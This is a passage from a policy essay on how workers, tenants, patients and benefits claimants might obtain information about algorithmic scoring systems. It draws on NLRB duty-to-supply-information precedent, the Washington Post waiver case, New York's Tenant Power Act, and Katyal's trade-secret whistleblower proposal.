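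The Board can now decide cases again. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two nominees, including a third Republican member. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the Board would begin rethinking union-friendly precedents from the Biden years. The third Republican matters because, by tradition, the Board overturns a precedent only if three members agree. General Counsel Crystal Carey also issued a memorandum that month targeting Biden-era precedent, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*.

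The basic duty to supply information predates the Biden administration. It rests on Supreme Court decisions from 1956 and 1967, which the Board can't overturn. The Board was still enforcing it in May 2026, when it ruled against a Florida gaming company that had refused to let a union watch video of an incident for which the company had disciplined two employees. Bloomberg Law reports that the company had raised confidentiality too late. The ruling came before the August confirmations, so it is only weak evidence of what the new majority will do.

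The Board could still narrow the duty in limited ways. It has recently recognized an exemption for privileged documents, and in June a majority declined to reconsider the exemption for bargaining notes. *Endurance* is probably the precedent to watch, because if it were overruled, employers could more easily argue that a contract already settles what information they must provide.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, warned that cases before conservative courts could invalidate the Act or make it unenforceable. Rhinehart (2026), in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, accuses the president of destroying the Board's independence. She is a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation.

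Some unions now avoid giving the Board cases that it could use to change the law. In October 2026, a union of Stanford University's resident assistants withdrew its petition the day before a scheduled election. The union feared that the Board would use the case to take bargaining rights away from student workers at other private universities. A union with a charge about AI might accept a modest settlement rather than risk a bad precedent.

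### Proposals to strengthen bargaining

On November 30, 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argued that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, and that they need unions to win the protections they want. It said unions had already secured limits on surveillance and protections against losing jobs to AI, and called on policymakers to strengthen collective bargaining through laws such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act.

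Earlier versions of that bill would have let the government fine employers up to $50,000 for an unfair labor practice. One maximum fine would matter little to Exxon, but 42 would total $2.1 million. Rhinehart says Republicans have repeatedly blocked such legislation.

Business groups have long opposed the PRO Act. One reasonable objection is that an employer can honestly misjudge which information is relevant, as even judges disagree about this. Employers could also fear that unions would send more requests in the hope of provoking a violation. Exxon complained that its Baytown complex received three times as many requests as its three other largest refineries combined, though Anzalone noted that differences in size or labor relations might explain this. Congress could meet both objections by fining only employers that fail to answer at all within a fixed period. An employer that explained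 its refusal on time would then face only the usual order if the refusal was wrong.

States can act for their own employees without Congress. The Center for American Progress' *State and Local Policymakers Can Raise Standards and Build Power for Workers* proposes making AI and other new technology a mandatory subject of bargaining for public employees. People who answer phones for a state agency would then have a much better argument for seeing how a scoring system works before the agency adopts it.

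### Contract clauses and the Washington Post case

A union can bargain for a clause that secures information in advance, without waiting for a new law. But such a clause can also limit what the union gets, as it did for The Washington Post's union.

In 1989 the Post settled a dispute by agreeing to give the union regular pay data without employees' names. A neutral reviewer could compare the data with a version that included the names, but could not copy anything. In 2005 the Post agreed to supply the data electronically, up to once a year. The union proposed adding names in 2014 and 2022, but each time it signed a contract without them. In August 2022 it formally requested salaries with names, partly to examine pay equity, and the Post refused.

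Judge Michael Rosas (2026), in *WP Company LLC, d/b/a The Washington Post*, recommended dismissing the case. Under the 1989 agreement, neither side waived its right to seek legal remedies in later disputes, so he didn't treat the agreement as an express waiver. But it was still in force, because it had no end date and both sides had to consent to any change. That fact, the union's failed proposals and its decades of accepting data without names together persuaded him that the union had given up its right to the names.

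The call center union should take the ruling seriously, even though it is only a recommendation unless the Board adopts it and it seems harsh to hold a union's failed proposals against it. If the union accepts a yearly error rate and repeatedly drops its demand for logs, the insurer could later argue that it has waived its right to them. A sentence preserving the union's legal rights may not be enough. The clause should also expire with the contract, and whenever the union drops a broader proposal, it should state in writing that it keeps its right to request the same information.

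The union can also use the clause to obtain a remedy the Board doesn't offer. The clause could give the insurer 15 working days to supply the records behind a disputed score, and bar it from using that score for discipline until it supplies them. An arbitrator could enforce this in the agent's own grievance, which would give the insurer a reason to answer quickly.

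## Extension: whether the labor-law balance can serve other affected people

Most people have no contract in which to put such a clause. About 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and tenants, patients and benefits claimants seldom have anything like one. The argument for giving them a union's kind of access to information has three premises:

1. People seriously affected by a decision need information to contest it.
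2. Labor law shows that a public body can weigh that need against secrecy case by case.
3. Lawmakers can create elsewhere the conditions that make this weighing work.

The law professors Andrias and Sachs take much the same view in *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021). They suggest that the law could impose duties like *Truitt*'s in housing, public benefits and education debt. They would prefer broader disclosure that doesn't depend on what the other side has said in bargaining, or on an organization asking for it.

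The first premise is hard to dispute, though people can sometimes win without the information, as the Houston teachers did when they got rid of their scores without seeing the formula. The second premise is only partly right. The Board has weighed the need for information against secrecy for decades, but it is slow, and it has apparently never ruled on a vendor's trade secret in an AI system. The third premise depends on what makes the approach work in a unionized workplace.

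### The conditions

A union and an employer have to deal with each other for years, so a union that leaked a prompt would face the same managers at the next negotiation. That is partly why Justice White would have trusted a union with the aptitude tests. The employer has a legal duty to answer the union's requests for information. The union can sign a confidentiality agreement and be held liable for breaking it, which matters because the *Detroit Edison* majority worried about leaks that nobody could punish. The union can also file a charge without paying for a lawsuit, because the General Counsel prosecutes it.

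Legislation can create the duty and the low-cost forum, but not an ongoing relationship between a landlord and a rejected applicant.

### Four people without a union

A call center agent without a union comes closest to meeting these conditions. She works for the same employer every day, and she and her colleagues may lawfully compare their scores and complain together. But the employer has no duty to tell them anything, and nobody can receive confidential material on their behalf. As *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes, individual workers rarely have the expertise or bargaining power to challenge a complex system.

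Individual rights don't make up for this. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) finds only modest protection in New York's law on hiring algorithms, and doubts that California employees will gain much from a right to opt out of AI-driven decisions. Congress could let employees elect someone only to receive information, as German employees elect a works council. Uruguay has done something similar for people who may have no employer. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a 2025 law there requires platforms to disclose their automated systems and the key parameters, and guarantees self-employed platform workers the right to bargain collectively.

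A man whose state agency uses an algorithm to cut his home care from 40 hours a week to 28 will probably depend on that agency for years. The agency must give him notice and a fair procedure, and he can usually read his file before a free hearing. In practice, people often don't get these protections. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that some states gave people no notice of an algorithmic decision, explained it poorly, or told them too little about how to appeal.

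His file also won't show whether the formula cut other people's hours for the same bad reason. A legal aid organization could ask about that on behalf of all its clients, and its lawyers could lose their licenses if they leaked a secret. The labor-law approach would suit him well because the state would only have to let the organization request information about the system as a whole.

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for back surgery already has good rights if she belongs to an employer's health plan. Federal rules require the plan to give her the specific reasons and, on request, free copies of the documents relevant to her claim, including any internal guideline it relied on. She can usually appeal to an independent reviewer whose decision binds the plan. Federal guidance on mental health coverage says a plan can't withhold its criteria for medical necessity by calling them proprietary.

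But those rights cover only her own claim. If reviewers overturn most of the software's refusals of back surgery, she and the next patient would both want to know. A patients' organization could ask every year how often refusals are overturned, and build a relationship with the insurer that no single patient has. Her employer would be a less reliable representative, because many large employers pay claims from their own funds and save money when the plan refuses one.

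The rejected tenant is the hardest case. Suppose she once withheld rent because her landlord wouldn't fix the heating. He filed to evict her, and a judge dismissed the case. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* (2026), tenants are regularly advised to withhold rent in such disputes, and even a dismissed filing can appear in background checks for years. When she applies for another apartment, a screening company gives her a low score, and the landlord there chooses someone else.

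The landlord must tell her that he used a screening report, and she can challenge false information in it, as a former director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in *Prepared Remarks of Director Rohit Chopra*. But the filing is real, so she has no false information to challenge. She needs to know how much weight the model gave to a case that the judge dismissed.

In its *2025 Consumer Reform Priorities to Protect Tenants* (2025), the National Consumer Law Center asks Congress to require screening companies to disclose their scores and explain how the model treats eviction and criminal records. The center advocates for consumers, and the companies would probably call the explanation a trade secret. Still, a fixed rule like this would help a rejected applicant far more than a right to negotiate, because she will probably never deal with that landlord again, and somebody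 else will have moved in long before anyone rules on her request.

### Proposals to copy labor law for tenants

The most detailed proposals to extend labor law's approach concern housing, but they mostly help people who already have a lease.

Klare's *A "Wagner Act" for Tenants* (2023), named after the 1935 law that protects unions, outlines a possible city ordinance. Once half the units in a building or district had chosen a bargaining representative, landlords would have to supply information "relevant to good-faith consultation." A housing board would hear complaints. While one of its orders against a landlord was in effect, tenants could pay their rent into escrow, which is a much stronger remedy than the NLRB has.

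Klare would let the board show sensitive financial records only to experts it appoints, and limit those experts to giving tenants general advice. This is stricter than Detroit Edison's offer, which let the union choose its own psychologist. Tenants might learn only that a rent increase looked reasonable.

He also thinks copying labor law in full would be a mistake, because employers have learned to use its election rules to resist unions. Under his proposal, tenants could choose a representative without an election and bargain across an entire city.

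The *Tenant Power Act*, a New York State Senate bill introduced in April 2026, repeats some of Klare's wording. Tenants in a majority of a building's occupied units could form a union by signing a petition. The union's members could then ask the landlord for relevant information, including income, expenses and loan terms. The landlord would have to give three months' notice of a rent increase. The bill's list of records doesn't mention algorithms, but if the landlord used software to set the increase, the union could argue that the software's inputs were relevant.

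The bill is weaker than Klare's draft on two of the conditions. Its information clauses set no terms for confidential material, and any member can make a request, so a landlord couldn't limit a secret to one accountable person. It also creates no housing board. A statewide association would keep records of complaints, but tenants would have to go to court, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The bill defines a tenant as someone with a lease or a similar right to stay, so it doesn't cover the rejected applicant.

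The New York State Senate's *Sen Salazar and AM Romero Introduce Tenant Power Act* (2026) lists supporters including Make the Road and the Action Lab, which led the work on the bill. In *Brace for the Tenant Power Act*, Spivack (2026) predicted an outcry from landlords and found it hard to imagine moderate Democrats backing the bill. Small owners have a fair complaint, because the bill covers buildings with as few as two units. Someone who rents out two apartments might have to show the tenants his mortgage. Klare's duty to disclose starts at ten units, which seems more sensible.

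New York City plans its own rules to recognize tenant unions. Its *Rental Ripoff Recap* (2026) leaves open which buildings the rules would cover, how much support a union would need, and what it could bargain over. The Legal Aid Society's *Statement on Mayor Mamdani's "Rental Ripoff Report"* (2026) welcomed the city's report. The head of Small Property Owners of New York called the hearings behind it "a rigged political show," City Limits reported. The Real Estate Board of New York said the city was unfairly characterizing the whole industry, according to Bubny's *REBNY Slams Rental Ripoff Report as Painting Industry with "Broad Brush"*. Both industry groups criticized the city's approach in general, and neither statement dealt with access to records.

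San Francisco already regulates tenant unions, which Popoola's *Tenants' Right to Organize* compares to labor unions. Such laws may matter less than their sponsors hope, since *Tenant Union Law* finds that tenant unions win concessions from landlords in places with and without collective bargaining laws, though strong laws can greatly improve their position.

### Objections

A screening company could object that it can't negotiate with everyone it scores. Suppose its scores contribute to a million refusals a year, and 2% of those applicants ask for their own results. At half an hour each, the 20,000 requests would take 10,000 hours, the work of about five full-time employees. The company could afford that, but if one request in twenty led to a dispute over secrecy, somebody would have to hold 1,000 hearings a year. Splitting the right in two would be better. Applicants would get their own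 data automatically, and only recognized organizations could ask about the system as a whole, so the company could answer each of those questions once.

Leaks are a bigger worry with strangers to the company than with unions. An applicant who will never deal with the company again loses little by posting its formula online, but an organization that leaked the formula would lose its access to company secrets. This is another reason to disclose secrets only to organizations.

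The objection that applicants will game a scoring rule once they know it is weaker where the surest way to raise a score is to pay the rent on time. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) compares secrecy about AI with an older debate in computer security, where experts have learned to distrust systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. The comparison is limited because an engineer can publish the design of a lock and keep the key secret, but a scoring rule has no key. People who know the whole rule may be able to exploit it. Telling applicants how the model treats dismissed evictions carries little of that risk, since they can't change what happened in past cases.

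Labor law reaches vendors only through the employer, but much can depend on the vendors themselves, as tenant screening shows. According to Upturn's *Comments to the FHFA on Tenant Protections*, hundreds of companies sell screening reports, disclaim responsibility for the landlord's decision, and often fail to investigate disputes. A new law could bind vendors directly, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act already binds screening companies on the accuracy of their reports. Even more simply, a public agency can refuse to buy a system unless the vendor agrees to open its records.

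Finding a representative whom people have chosen is harder. Nobody elects a legal aid office or a patients' charity, and such a group might drop a good complaint to stay on friendly terms with an insurer. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting the group obtain information but barring it from settling anyone's claim without that person's consent. Elections would be better where people share a building or a health plan, but a law can be less democratic than promised. The Tenant Power Act would enroll every tenant in the state in a new association unless they declined. One sponsor praised the association's "elected leadership," but under the bill the governor and legislative leaders would appoint all 15 directors.

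The objection that case-by-case rulings are slow and unpredictable is largely right. Exxon's union waited more than four years for a judge's recommendation, and the rejected tenant needs a home this month. The best solution is to settle common questions by rule, as OSHA did for secret chemical ingredients, and to weigh interests individually only for unusual material. A rule might require a screening company to supply, on the day of the refusal, the score, the main factors and how it treated any eviction record. Other affected people would then benefit from the lessons of labor law without going through most of its procedure.

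### Alternatives to a right to request

Lawmakers could also rely on other people to examine the system, or make the company publish information without waiting for a request.

| Approach | What it reveals | To whom | Cost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-style request | Whatever a dispute requires, including logs | A representative, on protective terms | Moderate, and dependent on the representative |
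| Public disclosure | Purposes, main factors, error rates | Everyone, including competitors | Slight for error rates, severe for prompts or code |
| Regulator-only access | Potentially everything | Officials | Low if they keep the material secure |
| Mandatory audit | Results of the tests that the auditor runs | The auditor, and others if the results are published | Low |
| Protected whistleblowing | Whatever an insider notices and can copy | A lawyer or an official | Low, but the company can't choose what leaves |

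Public disclosure suits the rejected tenant because she can benefit from it without a representative or a continuing relationship. If screening companies had to publish their error rates, landlords could also choose a more accurate one. But the man with the care budget couldn't learn from published averages why he lost 12 hours a week.

An audit can find a flaw that no applicant would notice in her own report. In a lawsuit against the screening company SafeRent, the plaintiffs alleged that its scores were systematically too low for Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers, partly because the model ignored the 73% of the rent that the voucher covered. With that voucher, a tenant in a $2,000-a-month apartment would pay only $540. Tech Policy Press' *Populist Candidates Need More Tech Policy* reports that SafeRent paid millions of dollars and accepted a five-year ban on using its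 scoring model without outside validation. The ban binds only one company for a limited time, and an auditor who doesn't test how the model scores voucher holders would miss the problem.

Regulators can see material that companies would not willingly give a tenant. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (UCLA Law Review, 2019) describes how US agencies already do this. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews drug makers' trial data and manufacturing methods in confidence. Some vendors resist even this limited access. When North Carolina required voting machine makers to deposit their source code with an approved agent, Diebold refused and eventually left the state. An affected person also depends on the regulator choosing to examine the system that affected them.

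### Katyal's case for whistleblowers

Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the government has been too reluctant to act on biased algorithms, so she looks to the employees who build them. Her proposal relies on a little-noticed part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. An employee can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade secret law, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee can also include the secret in a court filing under seal.

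Suppose an engineer at a screening company notices that the model ignores housing vouchers. She could take the code and test results to a lawyer, who would examine them before deciding whether to approach an agency. The material would stay with people who have a duty to keep it secret. Unlike an information request, this doesn't require anyone outside the company to know what to ask for.

Katyal cites figures on fraud as evidence that insiders find problems. Employees' tips led to nearly 40% of initial detections, and internal audits led to 16.5%. Bias may be harder to spot than fraud. A false invoice looks wrong to anyone who checks it, but an engineer may see nothing wrong with a biased model that is accurate on average.

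Katyal admits her proposal is only a partial solution. Code alone often doesn't show how a system behaves, so the engineer would need to bring data too. But the engineer can't take everything. In a case under another whistleblower law, a judge wrote that the law didn't authorize disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of a company's documents. Companies may respond by letting fewer employees see the model. And the immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, academics or watchdog groups.

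The immunity probably doesn't cover disclosures to a union either. Suppose a manager at the insurer discovers that the call scoring system is harsher on one accent. She could give the vendor's test results to a lawyer to investigate possible discrimination, but the vendor might sue her if she gave them to the union's president. The immunity also wouldn't stop the insurer from firing her, so she would need protection from another law. Congress could extend the immunity to cover disclosures to union representatives who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The union would then know which test results to request from the insurer, and could use them in bargaining even if the bias turned out to be legal.
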